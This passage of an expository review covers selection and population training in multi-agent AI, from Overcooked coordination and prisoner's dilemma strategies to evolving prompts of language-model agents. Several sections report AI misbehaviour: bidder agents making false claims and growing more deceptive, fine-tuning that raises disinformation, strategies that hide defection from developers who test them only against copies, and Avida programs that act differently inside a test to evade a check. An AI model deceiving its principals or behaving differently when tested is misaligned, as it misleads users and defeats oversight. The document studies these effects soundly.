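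Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with different agents in five kitchens. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred these agents to all the others. These agents also behaved more like people. In kitchens with two cooking pots, people and fictitious co-play agents used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favored one.

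Most of the benefit came from the partners' range of skill. When Strouse and colleagues kept only the fully trained version of each of the 32 partners, the agent's soup deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a program that imitates people, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner that acted at random. Adding more partners mattered less. When each partner was saved at three levels of skill, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with 4 partners, 10.6 after training with 32, and 10.8 after training with 128. Even the group of 4, which supplied 12 frozen partners of mixed skill, gave better results than 32 fully trained partners.

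A likely reason is that unskilled partners create situations that experts never do. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested whether agents fail with strangers because their habits clash or because they reach unfamiliar positions. They trained ten agents separately by ordinary self-play, then ten more by self-play that started each game from a position taken from games between different agents. The table gives average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary agents had trouble with strangers.

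| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with strangers | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Varied starting positions nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, where each cook has a separate room. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where the cooks block each other unless both walk around the ring in the same direction. Clashing habits probably matter more in that layout. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination, because an agent can do well with unfamiliar partners mainly by having seen enough positions.

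A varied pool of partners can also leave out preferences that people have. In a version of Overcooked where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, every well-trained partner makes onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that an agent trained with such a pool spoiled the soup of a human partner who used only tomatoes. Similarly, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that agents trained by population-based training or fictitious co-play did worse when the method of generating partners changed.

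### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha and colleagues trained agents with no partners except themselves but gave them a different kitchen in every game. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. Changing the layout is meant to keep agents from relying on a memorized routine, such as always walking to the third counter from the left.

They compared these agents with ordinary self-play agents, fictitious co-play agents and E3T agents, each of which had trained in a single kitchen. E3T is a form of self-play that adds random moves to one partner's behavior and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. Each method had 3 billion steps of training.

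In five standard kitchens, the agents trained on varied kitchens did best with unfamiliar partners of their own type, even though only the other agents had trained in those kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero. This shows how closely they had fitted their behavior to one kitchen, but it provides little evidence about partner diversity, since they had no chance to learn about other kitchens.

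In a fairer comparison, 80 people played with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. Agents trained on varied kitchens scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did, but lower than E3T agents. People nevertheless rated the agents trained on varied kitchens as the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to people may score lower when those people play badly.

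Neither of the two methods that beat fictitious co-play here used a population. Varied kitchens may work partly by producing varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) notes that different environments bring out different behavior in the partner. The benefits of varied environments and varied partners can also add up. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and Liang (2026) trained a population of self-play agents on many generated environments, then trained a new agent with that population. The new agent outperformed every method they compared it with when both the partners and the environments were unfamiliar.

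### Evolving rewards that make agents help each other

Practice with varied partners doesn't give an agent a reason to cooperate when it can earn more by letting others do the work. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) studied two games in which five agents collect apples for reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group then ends up with fewer apples.

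As in Capture the Flag, gradient training worked on a fast loop and population-based training on a slow one. Each agent learned from its own apples plus an internal reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from all five players' recent rewards. For each player j, the network received a running total

eⱼ(t) = 0.975 · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ(t) is the player's reward at step t, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. The slow loop evolved the weights of this reward network. Depending on those weights, an agent could find other players' apples rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant. Internal reward didn't count towards fitness. An agent that enjoyed seeing others eat still had to collect apples itself to be copied.

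Wang and colleagues varied how they grouped the agents and whether a group shared a reward network. Under assortative matching, they ranked agents by how cooperative each had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how much time an agent had spent cleaning.

| Reward network | Matching | What decided its fitness | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|---|
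| None | Random | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | – | The same |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own return | No more in Cleanup, somewhat more in Harvest |
| One per agent | Assortative | The agent's own return | Very many in both games |
| One shared by the group | Random | The group's total return | About as many as with assortative matching |

Selection on individual success failed when groups formed at random, because an agent whose reward network made it clean the water produced apples for four others, who could then outcompete it. Assortative matching without a reward network also failed, presumably because each agent's gradient updates still pushed it to stop cleaning. Matching worked only when selection could also change what the agents found rewarding.

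The shared reward network solves the problem differently, by giving all five players the same network, so that no selfish network can benefit from a generous one in its group. In terms of the Price equation, this removes selection within groups and leaves only selection between them. Sharing the network may matter more than scoring the group as a whole. When all five players share a network, their average individual return is a fifth of the group's total, so either measure would rank the networks in the same order.

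The agents' policies, unlike their reward networks, were still copied according to individual return. The agents cooperated anyway, which suggests that the shared reward outweighed any advantage that copying gave to free riders.

Such rewards can also be designed by hand. One that penalizes inequality between players, from earlier work by some of the same researchers, led to about as many apples. But the two games favored different rewards, which a designer might not have guessed in advance. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward agents for others' success, while Harvest needed a more complex reward, perhaps to discourage overpicking. The evolutionary method also requires agents to see one another's rewards exactly, and assortative matching requires a measure of cooperation that they cannot fake.

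### Training for payoff and training to take over

Selection can also favor agents that cooperate only with their own kind. Two studies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma illustrate this well because they used much the same evolutionary training but defined fitness differently. In each round, the two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

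Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to earn the highest average payoff against a large library of opponents. They trained most of these strategies with a genetic algorithm that by default kept the best 10 of 40 candidates in each generation. They then held a tournament with 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times.

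The trained strategies took the top 11 places in the tournament. The best ones never defected first, but they quickly retaliated and took advantage of weak opponents. They rarely outscored their opponent in a match. The top strategy averaged 2.96 points per round but won only about 48 of its 175 matches. A strategy that always defects won about 162 but did not rank near the top. Several opponents in the training pool defect for the rest of the match after one or two defections, so defecting early against them loses points. The strategies had trained against many of the tournament's opponents, so they might do less well in a different pool.

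Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, instead trained three strategies to take over a population. They used the Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size:

1. Every individual plays a match against every other.
2. The process picks one individual to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
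3. The copy replaces an individual picked at random.
4. This repeats until everyone plays the same strategy.

A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it ends up as the only strategy left in the population. In training, each candidate started as half the population, and an opponent from the library made up the other half.

Two of the three strategies evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognize each other, without anyone programming it. One, called TF1, cooperates twice and then defects. If its partner does the same, the two cooperate from then on. TF1 defects against nearly all other partners. TF2 has a different opening but behaves similarly.

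When handshakers defect against a partner who would have cooperated, they lower their own scores, but they can lower the partner's score more. Suppose a population of 14 contains 13 handshakers and one ordinary cooperator that retaliates. Ignoring the first few rounds, the handshakers earn 3 per round with each other, and both sides earn 1 when a handshaker meets the cooperator. Each handshaker therefore loses 2 points per round in only one of its 13 matches, while the cooperator loses 2 points per round in all 13. This is related to the spite effect, except that the handshakers impose the loss together.

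The newcomer's chance of taking over is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ Πₖ₌₁ʲ gₖ/fₖ), with j running from 1 to 13

where fₖ is the average payoff of the newcomer's type when it has k members, and gₖ is the average payoff of the handshakers. If the handshakers cooperated with everyone, both types would earn 3, every ratio would be 1 and the newcomer would take over one time in 14. With the handshake, the chance is about one in 215.

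Knight and colleagues measured almost the same effect. In populations of 14, groups of 13 TF1 or TF2 players resisted a single newcomer in 99.7% and 99.5% of cases respectively, averaged over the other strategies in their set of 164. Payoff-trained strategies were not among the 16 best resisters, but they were the best invaders. A single copy of the best invader took over the population in 21% of cases, three times the rate expected by chance. An invader mostly meets players with other strategies at first, so it benefits from cooperating with them, while a resident mostly meets players with its own strategy.

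Training for takeover doesn't always produce a handshake. The third strategy, TF3, instead cooperates with anyone who cooperates and tolerates only a few defections. Its training included a 1% chance of error in each move, which could disrupt a handshake, but it also used a smaller population and a simpler type of strategy. With one example of each, we can't tell which difference mattered. A handshake is also only a pattern of behavior, so TF2 cooperates with two unrelated strategies that happen to open in a similar way.

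### Cooperation from working out who the partner is

Handshakers use a fixed rule to tell partners apart, but gradient learners can learn to adapt to a partner during a match. In the right training pool, this leads to cooperation without any selection.

Ordinary gradient learners that train together in the iterated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, because each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early exception, a 2018 method called LOLA, in which each agent calculates how its own moves will change its opponent's next learning update. To their designers' surprise, LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move.

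Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to cooperate without building in any model of how the opponent learns. The agents are neural networks with memory of the whole match so far, so they can change their behavior during its 100 rounds while their weights stay the same. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained in this mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard policy-gradient method (A2C) and with a new method that predicts how the match will continue.

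To explain why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify each opponent from its moves and switch to the best reply within the match.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, that is, to make cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward.
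3. They trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

In this study, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gains 2 while its partner loses 1. Suppose an extorter cooperates 75% of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. If the partner always cooperates, it scores 0.5 per round and the extorter scores 1.25. If the partner always defects, it soon scores 0 per round, so an adaptive partner cooperates.

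Two copies of this extorter soon stop cooperating with each other, because each cooperates only after the other does, and then only three-quarters of the time. But either could raise its payoff from almost nothing to 0.5 by always cooperating, so learning pushes both towards more cooperation.

The mixed pool supports cooperation by keeping the agents adaptable. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the learners learned to defect. They also defected when told at the start of each match whom they faced, even though the pool was just as varied. With that information, an agent no longer has to watch its opponent and adjust, so other learners cannot shape its behavior by rewarding cooperation.

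This cooperation is conditional. The agents mostly defect against fixed strategies that don't respond to defection, and the best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to exploit it. Cooperation can also be unstable. In the third step, some pairs of A2C agents cooperated at first and later went back to defecting. The evidence so far comes from one two-player game and small networks.

### What a population contributes

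When partners' interests agree, an agent mainly needs to experience many situations, and training in a population is only one way to provide them. Random moves, generated kitchens and unusual starting positions all made a single agent trained by self-play a better partner.

When agents' interests conflict, varied partners alone aren't enough to produce cooperation, and they didn't produce it among agents that knew their opponents. Variety helped only when it forced agents to adapt in ways that others could influence. Matching cooperators with each other led to cooperation once the agents' rewards could evolve too. Selection between groups required the fewest extra conditions because it worked even with random matching, though a good hand-designed reward did about as well.

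The handshake strategies cooperate almost perfectly with their own copies but defect against nearly everyone else, so a developer who tested them only with their copies would miss the defection.

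## Populations of language-model agents under selection

Evolution strategies fine-tune a model's weights, but selection can also act on language-model agents without changing any weights, even when they all run on the same model. It then acts on whatever differs between the agents, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task), a strategy the agent has written down, or the user's choice of model.

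Engineers already use selection to improve prompts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which engineers keep the prompts that score best on a task, ask a language model to merge pairs of them, and ask it to reword the results. The engineer defines the score in these systems, but in several recent experiments a simulated market or game determines which agents last. None of these experiments trains a gradient learner on the same task, so they can't directly compare selection with gradient training, though they can help separate the effects of selection from those of competition and of the model's own habits.

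### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and had no calculator.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer and nothing for tokens. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

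The agents had no access to the payment rule, no feedback and no memory, so they couldn't plan for the market. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rule either.

A third, neutral condition had no payments and no bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

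| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent with average accuracy lost about 215 units per round in the market with fines, and one with average token use lost 209 in the market with token charges. At those rates, both would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

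Consistent with the results, the surviving prompts from the market with fines contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations", while those from the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Token charges also removed most of the variety. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

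### Correlated traits

Agents in the token market faced no penalty for mistakes, yet their accuracy collapsed, because Claude usually needs to write out its working to get these problems right. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and at 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create the correlation. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics that change together because of a shared cause.

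Suppose half the agents write out their working, use 500 tokens and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use 100 tokens and are right 10% of the time. If agents must pay for the tokens they use, those that write out their working lose 400 units per round and go bankrupt in the third round, while the others break even. Once copies of the surviving agents have replaced the bankrupt ones, the population's average accuracy has fallen from 50% to 10%.

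The replicator equation gives the general rule. If type i has a fixed trait value zᵢ, the population average z̄ changes at the rate

dz̄/dt = Σᵢ zᵢ · xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Cov(f, z)

A trait can therefore spread or disappear without having any effect on fitness, as long as it varies together with something that does.

Correlated traits aren't unique to populations, since the same equation can describe a single learner choosing among actions. A gradient learner rewarded with 100 minus its token count would probably also learn to skip its working and make more mistakes. In both cases the result would look like reward hacking. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, however, the population changed because some prompts were copied more often than others, not because any individual agent learned to exploit the payment rule.

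### Bias in how prompts mutate

A language model asked to vary prompts makes some kinds of changes more often than others. For example, it may tend to add detail to a short prompt, and a more detailed prompt may make an agent more careful. Such a tendency, called mutation bias, can change a population even without selection.

The Price equation, applied to individual agents instead of groups, separates the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting. The effect of selection is the covariance between an agent's accuracy and the number of copies it leaves (counting itself if it survives). The effect of rewriting is the second term, the average difference in accuracy between agents and their copies, which includes any mutation bias. In the neutral condition, the number of copies is not systematically related to accuracy, so only rewriting and chance can change average accuracy.

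Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but it affects how large the other effects appear. With fines, accuracy in round 25 was 57 points higher than in round 1, but only 27 points higher than in the neutral condition in round 25. With token charges, it was 27 points lower than in round 1 and 57 points lower than in the neutral condition. Both differences from the neutral condition are significant. The increase in token use in the market with fines is not, so selection may not have caused it.

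The neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting contributed in the market with fines, because prompts in the neutral condition went through more than twice as many rewrites. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the market with fines replaced 0.74 on average.

Selection also requires children to resemble their parents. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) tests whether agents with rewritten prompts do. The agents, all based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. To create a child, the model rewrote one agent's prompt using three replies from a second agent (the donor), with the goal of making the child behave a given percentage more like the donor. Chong and colleagues then compared how the three agents acted in eight scripted situations, scoring the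 child 0 if it acted like the first agent and 1 if it acted like the donor.

When the model rewrote the whole prompt and was told to take 0% from the donor, the median child still scored 0.30. When the model didn't see the donor's replies, the median child scored 0.39. Most of the apparent inheritance was therefore a side effect of paraphrasing. Telling the model to take 30% added only 0.10 to the score, while keeping the original prompt and adding short rules based on the donor's replies raised it by 0.33.

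Chong and colleagues let populations of 12 prompts evolve for 40 generations. Agents competed against each other for survival, but the researchers measured progress against a fixed panel of six founders. With free rewriting, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 because weak founders dropped out. Children scored no better than the agents they came from, and none of the three runs ended with an average above the best founder's score of 0.77. With added rules, the average reached 0.85, and all three runs passed the best founder.

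Some of the gain in Pilgrim and colleagues' market with fines could also come from good founders outlasting bad ones. Their method rewrites one parent's full prompt instead of combining two agents, so it may pass on more of the parent's behavior than free rewriting did in the negotiation game.

### Cooperation among agents that know the rules

Two years before Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, Vallinder and Hughes put the models of the time through a similar process in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents were told the rules of the game, their goal, and that the best-performing half would survive.

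In each generation, 12 agents started with 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds of the donor game. In each round, one member of a pair could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so recipients couldn't repay their donors. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and similar information about up to two earlier donors in the chain. They could therefore give less to agents that had been selfish.

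Vallinder and Hughes ran a population of agents for ten generations, five times per model. After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own versions.

Under the same selection rule, average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning that agents gave more, but fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little improvement on average, and several of its runs improved before cooperation crashed.

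Even Claude's success depended on the starting strategies. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in the three successful runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs.

A second version let donors punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude did better with this option, although it punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

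These differences could come from selection, from mutation bias, or both. In the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. A population can become more cooperative even if selection favors selfish agents, as long as mutation adds more generosity than selection removes.

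Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite the problem as a reason for their neutral condition. An equivalent control in the donor game would keep a random half of the agents in each generation. Since the agents knew the rules, that control would also show how much they could improve without selection by reasoning about each other's strategies.

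### Users who copy successful choices

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to people's choice of AI assistant. Each of 512 simulated users chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The models had written strategies for each attitude in advance and turned them into code, so the simulation could run without calling a model for every move.

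The assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64:

- In the public goods game, players keep a unit or contribute it. Contributions double and everyone gets an equal share.
- In the collective risk game, everyone earns a bonus if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players take a little or a lot from a resource that regrows, and it can run out for good.

After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one randomly chosen user. User i copied user j's model and attitude with probability

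1 / (1 + exp(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. This is fairly weak selection. If the other user earned 0.1 more, the chance of copying was 52.5%, compared with 50% for equal payoffs. Users also occasionally changed their model or attitude at random. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

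| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random changes of attitude were equally likely in both directions, so without selection about half the users would be Collective on average. Selection reduced that share in every case except the common pool game with groups of 4. Willis and colleagues attribute the higher Collective shares in small groups to group selection, since a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. A contributor to the public good also loses less in a small group, getting back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

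Cooperation was a disadvantage in the collective risk game, even in small groups, because Collective strategies contributed too often. Once half the group has contributed, further contributions are wasted, so an assistant that doesn't contribute earns more without risking the bonus.

Welfare depends on the model as well as the attitude, because the models interpreted the word "selfish" differently. Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely to start by cooperating than those of the other models. In the common pool game with groups of 4, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the Selfish attitude, and welfare still reached 91%. In the collective risk game with groups of 64, 80% of users ended up with Selfish GPT. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users, but in the common pool game with small groups it also raised welfare, because more users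 switched to Gemini.

Users in this simulation copied a model and an attitude, then drew a new strategy from a fixed collection. The experiment therefore shows which existing tendencies spread, but unlike the rewritten prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' work, it can't produce new ones.

The outcome can depend even more on the model when agents imitate successful peers and none are replaced. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents harvest a shared resource without telling them how their actions determined their payoffs. Agents could see how well others had done and adjust their own behavior, and they voted on a common rule for harvesting. Groups with neither feature survived for an average of 16.2 rounds out of a maximum of 50, compared with 17.6 for groups with only imitation and 27.1 for groups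 with only voting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents without a shared rule may imitate short-term winners, which amplifies random fluctuations.

In tests with a fast-growing resource, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish starting attitudes explained 2%. With a slow-growing resource, the figures were 6% and 2%.

### Competition without population selection

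Competing agents can also become more deceptive when the winners aren't copied. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents bid against each other for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real skills, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared each bidder's statements with its profile and counted false claims.

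The "evolution" in the title of Ying and colleagues' paper refers to one agent revising its own instructions. After a session of five rounds, the agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions once. The paper tested six models in 50 scenarios. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48% to 63%, averaged over the models, and the win rate rose from 6% to 37%.

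However, bidders already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite, depending on the model. The higher win rate is also hard to interpret. In the baseline test, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12%, so the client apparently hired neither of them in most sessions. An agent could therefore win more contracts without becoming better than its rival.

An agent told to bid honestly could also win, but it still made false claims. In a smaller test with three models, Ying and colleagues told some agents to win without lying and others that they could use deception. After the honesty instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract but made false claims in about 40% of turns. The auditor counted more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after a rewrite with no guidance on honesty. Strategies developed with encouragement to deceive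 transferred better to new scenarios, winning every contract for two of the models, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once most of a population uses it, rare alternatives can't spread. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it has no population for an honest bidder to invade. The prisoner's dilemma experiments with handshake strategies did test invasion, by adding a single newcomer and recording how often it took over.

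Gradient training on competitive success can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then fine-tuned the model on the one the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the simulated audience's comments. Both messages came from one set of weights, so this method selects among a model's outputs, not among competing models.

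The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for each problem, before training and after training with audience comments.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
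| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the relative increases are large, such as 189% for disinformation in Qwen's posts, but most start from low rates. Misrepresentation by Qwen, for example, rose by about four pitches in every 1,000.

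The trained models became more persuasive, though usually not by much. They won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with the original models, depending on the task. People also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Persuasiveness and dishonesty may be correlated in these models, much as token use and accuracy are in Claude. If so, the correlation varies by model, since disinformation in Llama's posts fell while the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches also fit this explanation poorly, because misrepresentation increased although its win rate barely changed. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen messages, the equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, would show how much of the change comes from training a model on its own writing.

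### What selection adds to competition

Competition can increase deception without any copying, so a rise in deception among competing agents doesn't by itself show that selection caused it. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market shows the effect of selection alone. The population adapted to the incentives even though each agent kept the same prompt for its whole life and had no information about those incentives.

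This difference affects which safeguards work. Keeping the payment rule secret, or stopping agents from rewriting their own instructions, could prevent the kind of change Ying and colleagues saw, but neither safeguard would have protected accuracy in the token market. Population-based training similarly brought back an incentive that Krueger and colleagues had removed from each learner's own updates.

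When agents know the rules, as in the donor game, selection and individual reasoning can both change behavior, and the final result doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate them in the bidding task by running three kinds of population. In the first, the prompts of successful bidders would replace those of unsuccessful ones, but no bidder would know the rules or see its results. In the second, replacement would be random. In the third, no prompts would be replaced, but each bidder could revise its own after seeing how it had done. If false claims rose more in the first population than in the second, that would be evidence for selection. The third would show how much bidders change by learning from their own results.

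The outcome would still depend on the base model, which determines how prompts mutate, what behavior they produce and which traits occur together. Pilgrim and colleagues used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking turned off. A model that could solve the same problems without writing out the steps could have cut its token use and stayed accurate.

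## Case reports: evolved programs that survive without doing the task

In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, prompts that made Claude inaccurate spread because they also made it brief. Researchers in digital evolution, who copy, mutate and select computer programs, have told similar stories for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them from the people who ran the experiments. Most describe a single event with no control group, but the best ones show what the system copied, what the designer measured and which trait spread.

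### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Avida is a simulated world of self-copying programs. A program that performs certain logical tasks runs faster and so copies itself faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs adapt to high mutation rates, separately from this speed advantage. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent, so copying speeds should never have risen.

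The programs' copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose despite the test. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. In the test they appeared not to copy at all, so the system let them through. In the main environment, they did the tasks and copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

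Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because programs now did the tasks only some of the time. If a program does a task with probability p, it passes the test with probability 1 − p and later benefits from the task with probability p. The chance of both is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

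The test deleted fast programs when it detected their speed, so the fast programs that survived were the ones whose speed it couldn't detect. This could happen without any program understanding the test's purpose.

### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray's Tierra had no task and no fitness score. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting it with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The copies spread through a shared memory, and once it was 80% full, the system began removing programs, usually older ones and those that had made the most errors. A program could write only to its own blocks of memory, but it could read and run any other program's code.

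Programs in Tierra find a piece of code by searching for a pattern that marks it, and this made parasites possible:

1. The original program marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110.
2. A mutation of one bit turns the first pattern into the second.
3. The mutant now calculates its length as 45 instructions and passes on only those 45, which don't include the copying routine.
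4. When the shortened offspring looks for a copying routine, it finds none in its own code. The search continues into nearby memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and the offspring runs a neighbor's routine instead.

The original program takes 813 steps to make each copy after its first, or about ten per instruction. A program of 45 instructions should therefore need little more than half as many steps, which is an advantage when every program gets the same processor time. But parasites can't replace their hosts completely. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the resulting errors get the parasites removed sooner, and the hosts recover.

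In other runs, 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later got past this resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", programs that exploited parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

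After hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs, because they relied on a neighbor to pass control back to them. Cheaters only 27 instructions long then spread by sitting between two of these programs and capturing control as it passed between them.

Ray had set the programs no task, but the parasites lost the only ability he had written into their ancestor, which was to copy itself. They spread because their neighbors could still do it. If a designer had tested each program alone for the ability to copy itself, the parasites would have scored zero.

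### Traits that protect copying itself

In genetic programming, a genetic algorithm mutates and recombines computer programs. Early users found that the programs kept growing until the runs became very slow. Most of the added code was inert, meaning that removing it didn't change what the programs did.

Inert code can spread because it makes random changes less likely to damage the working parts. Suppose two programs score equally well and each has 20 working instructions, but one has 20 inert instructions and the other has 180. Each offspring undergoes one random change, and any change to a working instruction ruins it. Half of the first program's offspring still work, compared with 90% of the second's. If the two start in equal numbers and have the same number of offspring per program, the longer program will be about 19 times as common as the shorter one after five generations.

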